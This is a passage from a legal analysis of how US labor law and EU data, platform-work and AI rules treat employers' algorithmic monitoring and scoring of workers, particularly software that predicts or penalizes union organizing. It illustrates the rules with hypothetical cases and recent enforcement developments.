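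The same test covers digital surveillance. *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management of Employees* (Abruzzo, 2022), a General Counsel memo better known as GC 23-02, collects the main cases. In one, an employer reviewed break-room camera footage to see who was handing out union literature. In another, managers at the National Captioning Institute deliberately monitored union supporters' Facebook posts. Covert surveillance can violate the Act as much as open surveillance.

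The employer's purpose can also matter. In a 1983 case about a store called The Broadway, senior managers watched employees as they left each night. The Board found this lawful because the aim was to deter theft.

Creating an impression of surveillance is a separate violation. The Board asks whether reasonable employees would assume from what the employer said or did that it was watching their protected activity. One employer broke this rule by telling workers that voice-activated security cameras were monitoring union activity. In another case, a manager pointed a video camera at workers, which was a violation whether or not the camera held a tape. An employer could therefore violate the Act by falsely claiming that its software can spot union supporters.

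A secret forecast like the Whole Foods heat map doesn't fit either rule well. Turnover and local unemployment are ordinary business data, so a manager who combines them may not have observed any organizing. If workers don't know about the score, it can't give them the impression that anyone is watching. The case against a forecast is stronger if it relies on questioning workers. Abruzzo argued that employers violate Section 8(a)(1) when they coercively question employees with personality tests designed to measure employees' likelihood of seeking a union. A staff survey with the same purpose might be open to that objection, although coercion would be harder to prove if answers were voluntary and anonymous.

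### Why monitoring installed before a campaign usually escapes

Suppose a company installs badge readers in January to keep strangers out, and workers begin organizing in June. The readers then record which workers gather in the same room after each shift. The company hasn't done anything out of the ordinary, because it is only continuing an existing practice. But if a manager searches the badge records in July to find out who attends the meetings, the company is using the system for a new and unlawful purpose.

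| What the employer does | Likely result under Section 8(a)(1) |
|---|---|
| Keeps running security cameras it installed before the campaign | Lawful |
| Searches the footage for people handing out union leaflets | Unlawful |
| Starts monitoring messages because it has heard about a campaign | Unlawful |
| Tells workers that the cameras record union talk | Unlawful, even if untrue |
| Continues to time every worker's pauses, as it did before the campaign | Usually lawful |

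Frerick and colleagues argue that this approach encourages employers to install invasive monitoring early. An employer that records everything from the first day can say that it changed nothing when an organizing campaign began. If it waits until it has a specific problem, a campaign may already be under way, which would make any new monitoring look suspicious.

Software makes the Board's test harder to apply than cameras did, because the test depends on whether the employer changed its behavior. In the badge example, the company may also have a model that retrains itself every month to predict resignations. By August the model has learned that people who gather after shifts often resign, and it raises their scores. The existing system now reacts to organizing, although nobody searched the records for organizers and only the model's weights have changed.

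### Penalizing workers for organizing

Section 8(a)(3) forbids discrimination in hiring, firing or working conditions that encourages or discourages union membership. If workers act together without a union, the claim falls under Section 8(a)(1), but the Board generally decides disputes about the employer's motive in the same way. It uses a test from *Wright Line*, a 1980 case, under which the General Counsel has to prove that:

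1. The worker engaged in protected activity.
2. The employer knew about it.
3. Hostility toward that activity was part of the reason for the penalty.

If the General Counsel succeeds, the employer can still win by proving that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. The third element makes this test harder for workers than the Sarbanes-Oxley standard for whistleblowers.

The Supreme Court made an exception to the requirement of proving a hostile motive in *NLRB v. Great Dane Trailers* (1967). The company had paid vacation benefits to employees who worked during a strike and refused them to strikers. The Court said that some discriminatory conduct is "inherently destructive" of important employee rights, and that the Board can then find a violation without proof of hostility, even if the employer had business reasons. If the harm to those rights is comparatively slight, the employer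 must show a legitimate and substantial reason for its conduct. If it does, the General Counsel must prove a hostile motive. Great Dane gave no reason, so the Court ruled against it without deciding which kind of harm it had caused.

*NLRB v. Erie Resistor* (1963) involved a clearer example of inherently destructive conduct. The company gave 20 years of extra seniority to people who worked during a strike, so strikers would still have been the first to be laid off long after the strike ended.

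### A picker's claim

In a hypothetical grocery warehouse without a union, software times the gaps between a worker's scans and counts any gap over five minutes as idle time. Anyone with more than 60 idle minutes in a week gets a written warning. One picker has 78 idle minutes, and she spent 45 of them talking with colleagues about asking for a raise. The software issues a warning, and her supervisor signs it after seeing only the total.

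She can probably show that her activity was protected, because discussing a joint request for a raise with coworkers is concerted activity. But she did it during working time, when an employer can insist that people work. The employer can't forbid talk about unions or pay while allowing other kinds of conversation. If the software also counts 45 minutes of talk about football, the company can say it warned her for not picking groceries.

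Her claim fails because the supervisor knew she had been idle but not that she had been talking, let alone about pay. Without that knowledge, there is also no hostility toward the activity. She would have had 33 idle minutes and no warning without the conversations, but under *Wright Line*, it isn't enough that protected activity caused the penalty if nobody who acted for the employer knew about it.

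The result could change if the supervisor had heard about the conversations. The General Counsel can prove knowledge and hostility through circumstantial evidence, such as suspicious timing or a false explanation. Suppose the supervisor had complained about "troublemakers" asking for raises and signed the warning the next morning. The company would then have to show that it would have warned her anyway. It would probably succeed if 40 other workers passed 60 minutes that month and all of them received warnings, but it would probably lose if only four did.

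Employers have both won and lost when defending dismissals with performance figures or algorithms. *Extraordinary Times, Extraordinary Measures*, Mignucci's 2025 article in a Columbia law journal, compares two Board decisions. Summit Logistics successfully defended a dismissal in 2002 by pointing to the worker's low performance figures. Cayuga Medical Center lost in 2018 because its own disciplinary model, the "Just Culture Algorithm", would not have led to the dismissal of the two union supporters it fired. An employer that relies on an algorithm therefore has to show that the algorithm produces the result the employer claims and that the employer follows it for everyone.

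The picker might also argue that timing every pause is inherently destructive, because organizing starts with conversations. That argument is weak under *Great Dane*, since the software penalizes a slow trip to the bathroom the same way it penalizes a pause to talk. She would have a much better argument if the company gave the best shifts to workers with high attendance scores and counted strike days as absences. Like Great Dane's vacation policy, that would deny people a benefit because they had gone on strike.

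A surveillance claim would probably fail too, because the company installed the software two years earlier to measure productivity and nobody used it to look for organizers.

### Whether a vendor or a model can "know"

An employer may be responsible for what a vendor's staff learn about organizing. Suppose an analyst at the software company reads the picker's messages, sees that she is planning to ask for a raise, and lowers her score. The Board can treat a contractor as the employer's agent, which would mean that someone acting for the employer knew about her activity and penalized her for it. The case is strongest if the employer hired the vendor to find union supporters.

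Abruzzo went further, arguing that both an employer and its software provider may violate Section 8(a)(3) if the algorithm makes decisions based on protected activity. The memo cited a 1941 Supreme Court decision against a company that refused to hire union supporters and a 1992 Board order against a consultant who had acted as an employer's agent. Neither case involved software, so Abruzzo was arguing by analogy. The analogy is convincing when a person gave the model a field for union activity, because that person knew what the model would use. It is much less certain when the model learned a proxy for union activity on its own.

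The software recorded the picker's pauses but not what she said. Even a more advanced model that gave extra weight to conversations would contain only a statistical association between talking and some outcome. The Board could count this as knowledge only if it accepted that a decision based on protected activity is enough, even if no person understood its basis. Frerick and colleagues describe Board law on algorithmic performance management as underdeveloped. They add that workers can rarely inspect a tool's design, so even a favorable rule might be hard to use.

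Workers can sometimes give their employer the missing knowledge themselves. Organizers may send management a letter naming the members of their committee, so that the company can't later deny knowing who they were. Workers could also tell management in writing that a particular score seems to track organizing, which would make it harder for managers to plead ignorance if they kept using the score without checking it. But workers who identify themselves give up the secrecy that protected them earlier in the campaign.

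### The framework proposed in GC 23-02

GC 23-02 proposed a way around the problems of knowledge and motive. Abruzzo started from two principles that the Board already accepted: that workers have a right to discuss organizing at work, and that they may keep their union activity confidential. Constant monitoring could defeat both, even if an employer never used the records against anyone. Abruzzo wanted the Board to decide such cases in four steps:

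1. The Board would presume a violation if an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken as a whole, would tend to keep a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity.
2. The employer could answer by showing that the practices were narrowly tailored to a legitimate business need, which it could not meet by less harmful means.
3. The Board would then weigh that need against the employees' rights.
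4. If the employer's need prevailed, it would still have to tell employees what technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information, unless special circumstances required secrecy.

The picker would not have needed to prove that her supervisor knew anything. The company would have had to explain why it timed five-minute gaps instead of counting orders per shift. If it had a good reason, perhaps that long gaps delay the loading of refrigerated trucks, it might have kept the system but told workers how it operated, so that they could save their conversations for lunch.

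Lawyers for employers objected immediately. Morgan Lewis' *Electronic Monitoring and Algorithmic Management* (2022) called the plan "new and unprecedented". Management Memo, a law blog for employers, concluded that Abruzzo apparently believed nearly all electronic monitoring violated the Act. That overstates her position, since she acknowledged legitimate reasons for monitoring and would have let employers justify it. But the first step of her proposed test was broad enough that employers would have had to justify many ordinary systems.

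### The rescission and the Board in late 2026

The General Counsel uses a memo to instruct the agency's lawyers on what to argue. The memo doesn't bind employers, and the proposed framework would have become law only if the Board had adopted it in a case, which it did not. President Trump dismissed Abruzzo and Board member Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. Wilcox's dismissal left the Board with two members, and it needs three to decide cases.

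On February 14, 2025, the acting General Counsel, William Cowen, withdrew a long list of memos, including GC 23-02. Cowen (2025), in *Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda*, gave the agency's backlog as the general reason: "if we attempt to accomplish everything, we risk accomplishing nothing." He withdrew some of the memos pending further guidance but rescinded GC 23-02 outright. The agency's lawyers therefore stopped pressing for the memo's new framework. The older rules it summarized remained in force because they come from Board and court decisions.

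*Citing Backlog, NLRB GC Won't Issue Policy Priority Memo* (Ryan, 2026) reported in January that General Counsel Crystal Carey had declined to list the precedents the Board should reconsider. By August, the Board had a third Republican member, giving Republicans the three votes it has traditionally required to overturn a precedent (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Watch This Space*, 2026). Carey issued a list on August 26. The law firm Jackson Lewis counts seven Biden-era precedents that she had already asked the Board to change and six more that she planned to challenge before the Board, which had a 3–1 Republican majority.

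One of the targets listed in CDF Labor Law's *GC Carey Issues Much-Anticipated NLRB Guidance* (2026) is *Stericycle*, a 2023 workplace-rules decision that could affect monitoring. Under *Stericycle*, a rule that looks neutral is presumed unlawful if it has a reasonable tendency to discourage protected activity, unless the employer shows that a narrower rule wouldn't serve its interest. The picker could argue that the limit of 60 idle minutes is such a rule, which would again avoid the question of what her supervisor knew. If the Board returned to its 2017 approach, it would weigh the rule's effect on workers against the employer's reasons in a way that favors employers more.

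The new majority made its first policy reversal in September. It ended a set of tests that gave workers leeway for outbursts during protected activity, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. Law360's follow-up, *Trump NLRB's Unique 1st Policy Reversal Leaves Questions*, reports that the procedural grounds for the decision left the Board's view of the issue somewhat uncertain.

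Board precedent remains binding until the Board overturns it. Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, told regional offices to keep investigating and prosecuting cases under existing Board law. Appointees of both parties have also supported the ban on spying. The Board decided the National Captioning Institute case in 2019, during Trump's first term.

Enforcement may matter more to most workers than legal doctrine. Conn Maciel Carey's *NLRB’s General Counsel Signals New Priorities* describes a February 2026 memo that favors settling cases. *Trump’s NLRB Doesn’t Want to Investigate Worker Complaints* (Boyle, 2026), a critical magazine article, argues that the agency lacks staff and has made complaints harder to submit. Any such obstacle is particularly serious for workers who suspect they are being secretly scored, because they can show little evidence until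 an investigator obtains the company's data.

### Mignucci's argument for a stricter rule

Mignucci argues that the Board should treat an employer's unilateral use of algorithmic management as unlawful surveillance, even if the employer has a legitimate business reason. The Board already forbids managers from searching emails for signs of a union campaign, and Mignucci thinks software that tracks workers' every movement all day discourages organizing at least as much. Under the present test, monitoring becomes easier to defend as it becomes more common, but in Mignucci's view it makes little sense to permit such software just because it is routine.

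The argument relies on the claim that such monitoring prevents organizing. Mignucci cites a 2024 analysis of five studies in which management by algorithm made people less motivated to help their co-workers, apparently because they came to see those co-workers more as objects. This matters because organizing depends on trust, but the studies didn't measure support for unions. Mignucci also points out that only one Amazon warehouse had unionized by early 2025, but Amazon used many other tactics against unions, so this is weak evidence of the software's effect. Starbucks is a partial counterexample, because its automated scheduling helped motivate a union campaign. Mignucci replies that Starbucks stores are small and that software doesn't rate baristas' performance as it does warehouse workers'.

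Mignucci argues that GC 23-02 didn't go far enough, because Amazon could probably show a business need for its monitoring, and disclosure wouldn't give workers any more time to talk. Mignucci proposes that the Board order the employer to bargain with its workers about the software, even if most of them had not chosen a union. All workers could attend the talks, which would cover what data the company collects, how it uses the data, when the data can lead to a penalty, and how to appeal. Any agreement would cover only algorithmic management.

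This remedy has a weak legal basis. The Supreme Court suggested in 1969 that the Board might order bargaining without proof of majority support after outrageous and pervasive violations, and one federal appeals court later endorsed the idea. Another appeals court rejected it in 1983, and the Board itself abandoned such orders in 1984. Mignucci also acknowledges that the Act can require an employer to negotiate but not to agree, and that a small group of workers in a workplace of 1,000 has little power to force an agreement.

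The Act also bars the Board from reinstating anyone fired for cause. In one case, a brewery broke the law by installing hidden cameras without bargaining with its union, but the Board still could not undo the discipline of workers whose misconduct the cameras had recorded. Mignucci suggests that the Board could decide that tiny violations detected only by software don't count as cause. The suggestion draws on the reasoning behind the outburst tests that the Board has since discarded. Mignucci expected little progress on any of this before 2029.

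Workers who already have a union are in a stronger position because their employer must bargain with the union over surveillance that affects working conditions and give it relevant information. The Teamsters used this power in 2023 to win a ban at UPS on discipline "based solely on technology". The picker and her colleagues could seek a similar clause, but they would first have to unionize while still subject to the system they want to limit.

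### Employers' case for the present rule

Employers need to know who is working, whether goods are disappearing and whether a forklift driver is speeding. The Supreme Court has called their right to maintain discipline "equally undisputed" with workers' right to organize. The present rule is fairly clear that a company may monitor everyone for business reasons but may not spy on an organizing campaign. Under the first step of Abruzzo's proposed test, a company would have had to predict how the Board would judge all its systems together.

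Employers also argue that software can make discipline fairer. In a 2018 letter to the NLRB that Mignucci cites, a lawyer for Amazon defended a dismissal by saying that the company set productivity rates for the whole facility and generated warnings without input from supervisors. The lawyer called the criteria "entirely objective". If that is accurate, a supervisor who dislikes unions has less chance to single out an organizer. But supervisors could still override a warning, and might do so more readily for some workers than others.

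Monitoring also benefits some workers. In survey research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, unionized workers were more likely to say that their employer used monitoring for health and safety. This finding supports Mignucci's preference for bargaining rather than an outright ban, but employers can also fairly cite it against the view that the technology is harmful in itself.

The weakest part of the employers' case is the assumption that a rule applied equally to all workers affects them all equally. Under a limit on idle time, a worker who likes to chat loses a little pleasure, but an organizer may lose the only chance to meet people on the shift. Congress wrote the Act partly to protect that chance. Still, a legal test based only on such effects would also cover an assembly line too noisy for conversation, and the Board would need some way to decide how much quiet or free time an employer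 must give its workers.

### Reports about consultants

Since 1959 the Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act has required employers and consultants to file public reports on certain efforts to influence workers' decisions about unions. An employer must generally report what it spends to get information about workers or a union in connection with a labor dispute, which can include spending on surveillance technology. It wouldn't have to report ordinary productivity software just because an organizer later appeared in the software's records.

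Consultants who only give the employer "advice" and don't speak to workers are exempt from reporting. A consultant who rates workers in a spreadsheet for managers may not have to file anything. When the Labor Department tried to narrow this exemption in 2016, it estimated that annual reports from consultants would rise from 387 to 4,194, and those from employers from 957 to 2,777. A court blocked the change, and the department withdrew it in 2018. According to Frerick and colleagues, even those who must report often don't, and the reports they do file tend to be late and uninformative.

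### Credit-reporting law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act may give workers a better way to discover a score that an outside company produced. A consumer report under the Act can include information about a worker's character, reputation or way of life, if a company regularly assembles such information and supplies it for employment decisions. The employer must get the worker's permission before obtaining a report, and must usually give the worker a copy before a dismissal or other adverse action based on it. Workers can sue without relying on a government lawyer.

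Frerick and colleagues argue that a union-risk rating of an individual could be a consumer report. They rely partly on the reasoning in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's withdrawn 2024 guidance, which covered vendors that train scoring models on data from outside the client company. Workers can still make the same argument in court despite the withdrawal. Job applicants are making a similar argument in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in early 2026 over hidden reports that the company allegedly produced about them. The case was still pending in July.

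The law wouldn't help the picker if her employer built its own software and used only its own records. It might help if a vendor combined her scans with her social media posts or data from other employers. Even then, she may already have consented by signing a general form on her first day. A score for a whole store is also unlikely to count as a consumer report, which has to concern an individual.

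### State laws

State laws mostly require employers to tell workers about monitoring or automated decisions. The table combines descriptions by Frerick and colleagues with Mignucci's account of warehouse laws.

| State | Main protections for workers |
|---|---|
| California | Access to personal data, with rights to correct or delete them; limits on unnecessary collection; disclosure of warehouse quotas |
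| Colorado | From 2027, notice of automated employment decisions, correction of wrong data and human review |
| Connecticut | Written notice of electronic monitoring; a 2026 law requiring notice of automated employment decisions |
| Delaware | Notice of phone, email and internet monitoring |
| Illinois | Consent for biometric data; since January 2026, a ban on automated decisions that discriminate by protected characteristics |
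| Maine | A 2026 law requiring notice of surveillance and letting workers refuse tracking apps on their own phones |
| New York | Notice of electronic monitoring; access to work-speed data and a ban on discipline under undisclosed warehouse quotas |

New York's warehouse law would probably help the picker most. She could ask for her speed data and challenge the warning if the limit on idle time counted as a quota and the company had never disclosed it. She wouldn't have to prove that anyone knew about her conversations. But if the company had properly disclosed the limit, she couldn't challenge the warning this way.

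None of these laws clearly forbids using a score to obstruct organizing. Frerick and colleagues think California's privacy law comes closest, because it limits data collection to what is reasonably necessary for legitimate purposes, and they don't consider fighting a union to be one. Even if they are right, workers can't sue to enforce that limit. Illinois lets workers sue over biometric data, which has made its biometric privacy law much more effective. The state's newer rule on automated decisions covers characteristics such as race and sex, so it wouldn't protect someone merely for belonging to a union.

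States generally may not regulate conduct that the National Labor Relations Act arguably protects or prohibits, under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959). Courts might therefore strike down a state law against software that predicts union support, because regulating that conduct is the National Labor Relations Board's job. A general privacy law that applies to all worker data is more likely to survive, though it may protect organizers less directly.

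In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself; that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

### Bills in Congress

Three federal bills would change the picker's legal position more than any of the state laws. The No Robot Bosses Act would forbid employers to rely mainly on automated systems for employment decisions and would give workers a right to human review. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would limit data collection to what is strictly necessary for a legitimate employment purpose and ban the use of worker data to monitor union activity. The PRO Act, a broader labor bill, would narrow the exemption for consultants' advice and let workers sue employers directly for violating their right to organize.

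All three were still proposals in July 2026, when Frerick and colleagues urged Congress to pass them. Any that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Under the Stop Spying Bosses Act, the picker's employer could still time her scans if it showed that it strictly needed to, but it could not use the results to find out who was asking for a raise on behalf of a union.

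## What do European rules forbid outright?

European Union law bans some kinds of profiling even when nobody suffers a penalty. The strongest ban protects people who work through apps by forbidding companies such as Uber from using software to predict who will strike or join a union. Other workers rely on a general ban on processing sensitive data, which has many exceptions, and on the AI Act, whose bans mostly cover other practices. No EU rule clearly forbids an ordinary employer from using a score that predicts resignations and happens to penalize organizers.

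### Predicting who will organize

The ban for app workers is in Article 7 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. Under it, a platform may not use automated systems to:

- predict whether someone will exercise fundamental rights, including freedom of association and collective bargaining
- infer trade union membership, political opinions, health, ethnic origin and several other traits
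- process personal data about private conversations, including those with co-workers and their representatives
- process personal data about anyone's emotional or psychological state
- collect data about people while they are neither working nor offering to work
- identify someone by comparing their face or other biometric data with a database.

The bans apply from the start of recruitment, and the article has no exception for business needs. Platforms can't rely on consent either, because a courier who refuses might lose work.

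Suppose a food delivery app has 2,000 couriers in one city. Its software uses their missed shifts, complaints and usual waiting places to estimate each courier's chance of joining a strike on Saturday. The company then hires 300 temporary couriers for that day. It broke the law under Article 7 when it made the estimates. A law against retaliation wouldn't help the couriers, because the company penalized nobody. Under the US surveillance test, the company could reply that it had only used its ordinary records.

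This also makes a violation easier to prove. The grocery picker in the earlier example lost her case because her supervisor didn't know what she had discussed. A European courier wouldn't have to show what a manager knew or why they acted. An inspector would ask what the platform built its model to predict, and platforms must give the authorities detailed information about their systems on request. They must also tell couriers the main factors in automated decisions and how much each one counts.

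The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and peaceful assembly as well as union activity, so the ban should also cover forecasts of who will attend a political march. It probably also covers forecasts of who will report wrongdoing, because the EU's Whistleblower Directive treats such reports as an exercise of free expression.

A platform could still try to avoid the ban on predicting the exercise of rights by having its model predict something else, such as which couriers will stop working in the next month. It could then say that it complies, even if the model gives organizers high scores. The ban on processing data about private conversations is harder to avoid because it applies whatever the purpose. A model that counted messages between couriers would probably violate it, but one that used only missed shifts might not.

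The ban also covers strike forecasts for whole districts of a city if the software makes them from individual couriers' records. The platform could probably make a forecast lawfully if it used only local unemployment and rents, which are not personal data.

### Who is left out

The directive covers only digital labor platforms, which use automated systems to organize paid work by individuals at a customer's request, at least partly through a website or app. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Article 7 does not protect a warehouse picker, hospital clerk or office worker with an ordinary employer, even if the employer buys the same software as a platform.

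The EU's Platform Work Directive extends its limits on data use to self-employed couriers because automated systems affect their privacy and earnings much as they affect employees'. US labor law, by contrast, excludes contractors. The directive also requires platforms to provide a private channel where workers can talk to one another and to their representatives, and bars platforms from monitoring it. This matters for organizing because couriers usually have no break room where they can talk.

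Once its country has put the directive into national law, a platform that breaks Article 7 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### A deadline that most countries missed

Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* that four governments implemented the law by the December 2, 2026 deadline, and that unions warned some countries planned to weaken existing labor law. Haász (2026), writing for the Hungarian news site 444, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted only three, without Lithuania, and found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law.

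Haász notes that, among the countries late in implementing the directive, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their government has put it into national law. A courier in Berlin whose platform predicts strikes can ask a German court to interpret existing law in line with the directive, but can't sue the platform for violating Article 7 itself. The European Commission can take late governments to court, but this is slow. Germany missed the December 2021 deadline for putting the Whistleblower Directive into national law, and the EU's Court of Justice didn't fine it until 2025, when it imposed a €34 million penalty.

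### Data that reveal union membership indirectly

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers ordinary employers too. Article 9 bans processing personal data that reveal political opinions, trade union membership, religious beliefs and certain other traits, unless an exception applies. An employer's business interests alone do not qualify as an exception. An employer may, for example, record union membership if national law requires it to deduct union dues from pay. Explicit consent is another exception, but regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

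The Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" broadly in three cases that had nothing to do with unions:

- In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian rule that published officials' declarations of interests online. The declarations included the name of an official's spouse or partner, from which readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation. The Court held that this was enough to make the information sensitive.
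- In 2023 it held that a record of visits to certain websites could be sensitive. It made no difference whether the conclusion was correct or whether the company, Meta, wanted to know it.
- In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else. A certain degree of probability was enough.

Together, these rulings cover many proxies. A list of employees who visited a union's sign-up page would almost certainly count as sensitive data, even if some were only curious. The employer couldn't defend itself by saying it had collected the web traffic for security.

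Article 9 also has a narrow exception for facts that people have clearly made public themselves. In another 2024 case, the Court held that a man's public mention of his sexual orientation did not allow Facebook to process other data about it for advertising. By the same reasoning, an employee's public "vote yes" post would not allow the employer to search for other evidence of union sympathies.

However, Article 9 covers only the traits it lists. Workers who jointly ask for a raise may not belong to a union or want to join one, and a report of wrongdoing isn't a political opinion. The picker and the billing clerk in the earlier examples could therefore fall outside it.

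The GDPR doesn't govern police work against crime. A separate EU directive lets police process political opinions only where strictly necessary, and national security is largely outside EU law. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, can rule on some of what EU law leaves out. In 2019 it held that the United Kingdom had violated John Catt's right to private life by keeping police records of his attendance at demonstrations. Catt was a peace campaigner in his nineties who had never been convicted of a crime. The court based its decision partly on the stronger protection that information about political opinions needs.

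### H&M's employee files

In October 2020 the data protection authority in Hamburg fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million for recording details of the private lives of several hundred employees at a service center in Nuremberg. This is the best-known GDPR penalty over employee files, and it did not involve prediction. Managers had kept the records since at least 2014. After a vacation or illness, a supervisor would hold a "welcome back talk" and then write down what the employee had done on vacation, or their symptoms and diagnosis. Supervisors also learned about family problems and religious beliefs from casual conversations.

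Up to 50 managers at H&M could read the notes. The company combined them with performance evaluations to build profiles that it used in employment decisions. H&M apologized and agreed to compensate the employees.

The case shows that a regulator can punish an employer heavily for data fusion without proving that any particular person lost a job because of it. But the regulator found out by chance, and the files might still be in use if they had been better secured. In October 2019 a configuration error made them visible across the company for a few hours, and the press reported it.

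### Decisions made by software alone

The GDPR also restricts decisions with serious effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it to accept or refuse customers. The restriction may therefore also apply to an employer whose supervisor approves whatever the software recommends.

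Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems, Simet and Bacciarelli report. The rule applies whether or not the software targeted dissent, so it would help a driver dismissed after a protest. It wouldn't apply if a manager had seriously reviewed the score and agreed with it.

### What the AI Act bans

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a short list of AI uses and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" ones. The original bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Violating them can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue.

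One ban covers software that uses biometric data, such as faces or voices, to sort individuals by political opinion, trade union membership or certain other traits. It would stop a company from selling a camera marketed as able to recognize union supporters by their faces. Few employers would want one, because there is little reason to think it would work. Software that recognizes a particular person at a rally is a more realistic threat, but it identifies people without sorting them by opinion, so this ban does not cover it. A separate rule in the Act limits police use of live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack.

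Another ban covers AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interpreted the ban as applying only to emotions inferred from biometric data. A call center may not use software to detect anger in its employees' voices. The ban does not cover software that detects anger in the text of their emails, although a platform that used such software on couriers would violate Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive.

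A third ban covers social scoring, with or without biometric data. It applies to AI that rates people over time by their social behavior or personal characteristics, if the score leads to worse treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behavior. Private companies are subject to it as well as governments. An employer might violate it by cutting a cashier's hours because AI gave the cashier a low score based on personal Facebook posts. This use of the ban is largely untested.

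Most employment software falls under the high-risk rules. These regulate AI for hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring performance and assigning tasks according to a person's behavior or traits, without forbidding it. Companies that sell these systems will have to reduce risks to fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias and make human oversight possible. Employers will have to keep logs, assign trained people to supervise the system, and tell workers and their representatives before using it.

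These duties were to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. The same law added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but it added no ban on scoring workers.

### A resignation score under each rule

The company with 1,000 workers in the earlier example forecast resignations from messages to other teams, complaints and shared breaks. The forecast rose only with the probability that someone was organizing. If the company were in the EU, the rules would probably apply as follows.

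| Rule | Does it forbid the score? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 7 | No | The company is an ordinary employer |
| GDPR ban on sensitive data | Possibly | The score separates organizers from others, but nobody set out to identify them |
| AI Act ban on biometric sorting | No | The model uses no biometric data |
| AI Act ban on emotion recognition | No | The model doesn't analyze faces, voices or typing |
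| AI Act ban on social scoring | Probably not | The data come from work and affect only work, so the treatment would have to be unjustified or disproportionate |
| AI Act high-risk duties | No | They regulate such systems, and only from December 2027 |

The GDPR is the workers' best chance. Among the 90 people with at least two signals, 72% were organizing. A worker could argue that this is more than "a certain degree of probability", and that under the 2023 ruling the company's intent doesn't matter. The company could reply that nobody can tell from a resignation forecast of 17.2% whether someone belongs to a union. In the Court's cases, ordinary people could draw the conclusion from a spouse's name or a medicine order, but here they would need the model and a list of known organizers.

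The company's reply has some merit. If data counted as sensitive whenever a sensitive fact could be inferred from them with enough computation, nearly all workplace records would qualify, and employers would struggle even to run payroll. But the reply is much weaker if a manager knows that shared breaks usually mean organizing, or if the software shows the three signals beside the score. No ruling has settled when the possibility of such an inference makes data sensitive.

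If the company were a delivery platform, Article 7 would probably forbid the message counts, though the other two signals would still track organizing.

### Deliveroo's penalty for missed shifts

In 2020 a court in Bologna, Italy, applied discrimination law to a proxy of this kind. The delivery company Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by reliability, and those with better records could book the following week's shifts before everyone else. Riders who missed a booked shift fell in the ranking. The court ruled the system unlawful because, as Simet and Bacciarelli explain, it reduced riders' access to shifts even when they had missed work because they were sick or on strike.

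The ruling against Deliveroo rested on an apparently neutral rule that put strikers at a disadvantage without adequate justification. The software had no field for strikes, and the unions that sued didn't have to show that a manager knew who had joined one. Deliveroo, which had already stopped using the system, objected that nobody had proved a single actual case of discrimination.

The reasoning would suit the company with 1,000 workers. Italian courts treat union activity as an expression of personal belief, which discrimination law protects. However, the EU's equality directive for employment mentions religion and belief but not trade unions, so judges in other EU countries could disagree.

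### Objections from business and unions

Companies objected to the AI Act mainly because they could not yet know how to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, called for a two-year pause. The European Union largely accepted this reasoning a year later. It said technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

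This is a good reason to delay duties such as testing a model's accuracy, which are hard to meet without an agreed standard. But the law also postponed the duty to tell workers that a system exists, and there the reason is weak because an employer needs only a letter to tell them.

Trade unions and digital rights groups opposed the delay, arguing that it put companies' convenience ahead of people's rights. The exemption for existing systems supports their complaint. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market before December 2, 2027 has to meet the new requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified. A private employer could therefore install a scoring system in November 2027 and use it unchanged for years without meeting the requirements,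 though the bans would still apply. It is unclear whether routine retraining on new data would end the exemption.

Uber responded to the platform work directive by asking for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer", the Luxembourg magazine Delano reported. That objection mainly concerns the rule that can turn contractors into employees. It is not an argument against Article 7, because a platform can let couriers choose their hours without predicting whether they will strike.

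The larger dispute is whether to extend such bans to ordinary employers. The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that would cover algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors, evaluates or disciplines work. Its summary of the plans, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), mentions more transparent automated decisions and protection from "excessive monitoring", but not a ban on predicting union activity. Pape (2026) cautions in a European Parliament briefing, *Towards a quality jobs act*, that the Commission may not propose new measures in every area it is considering.

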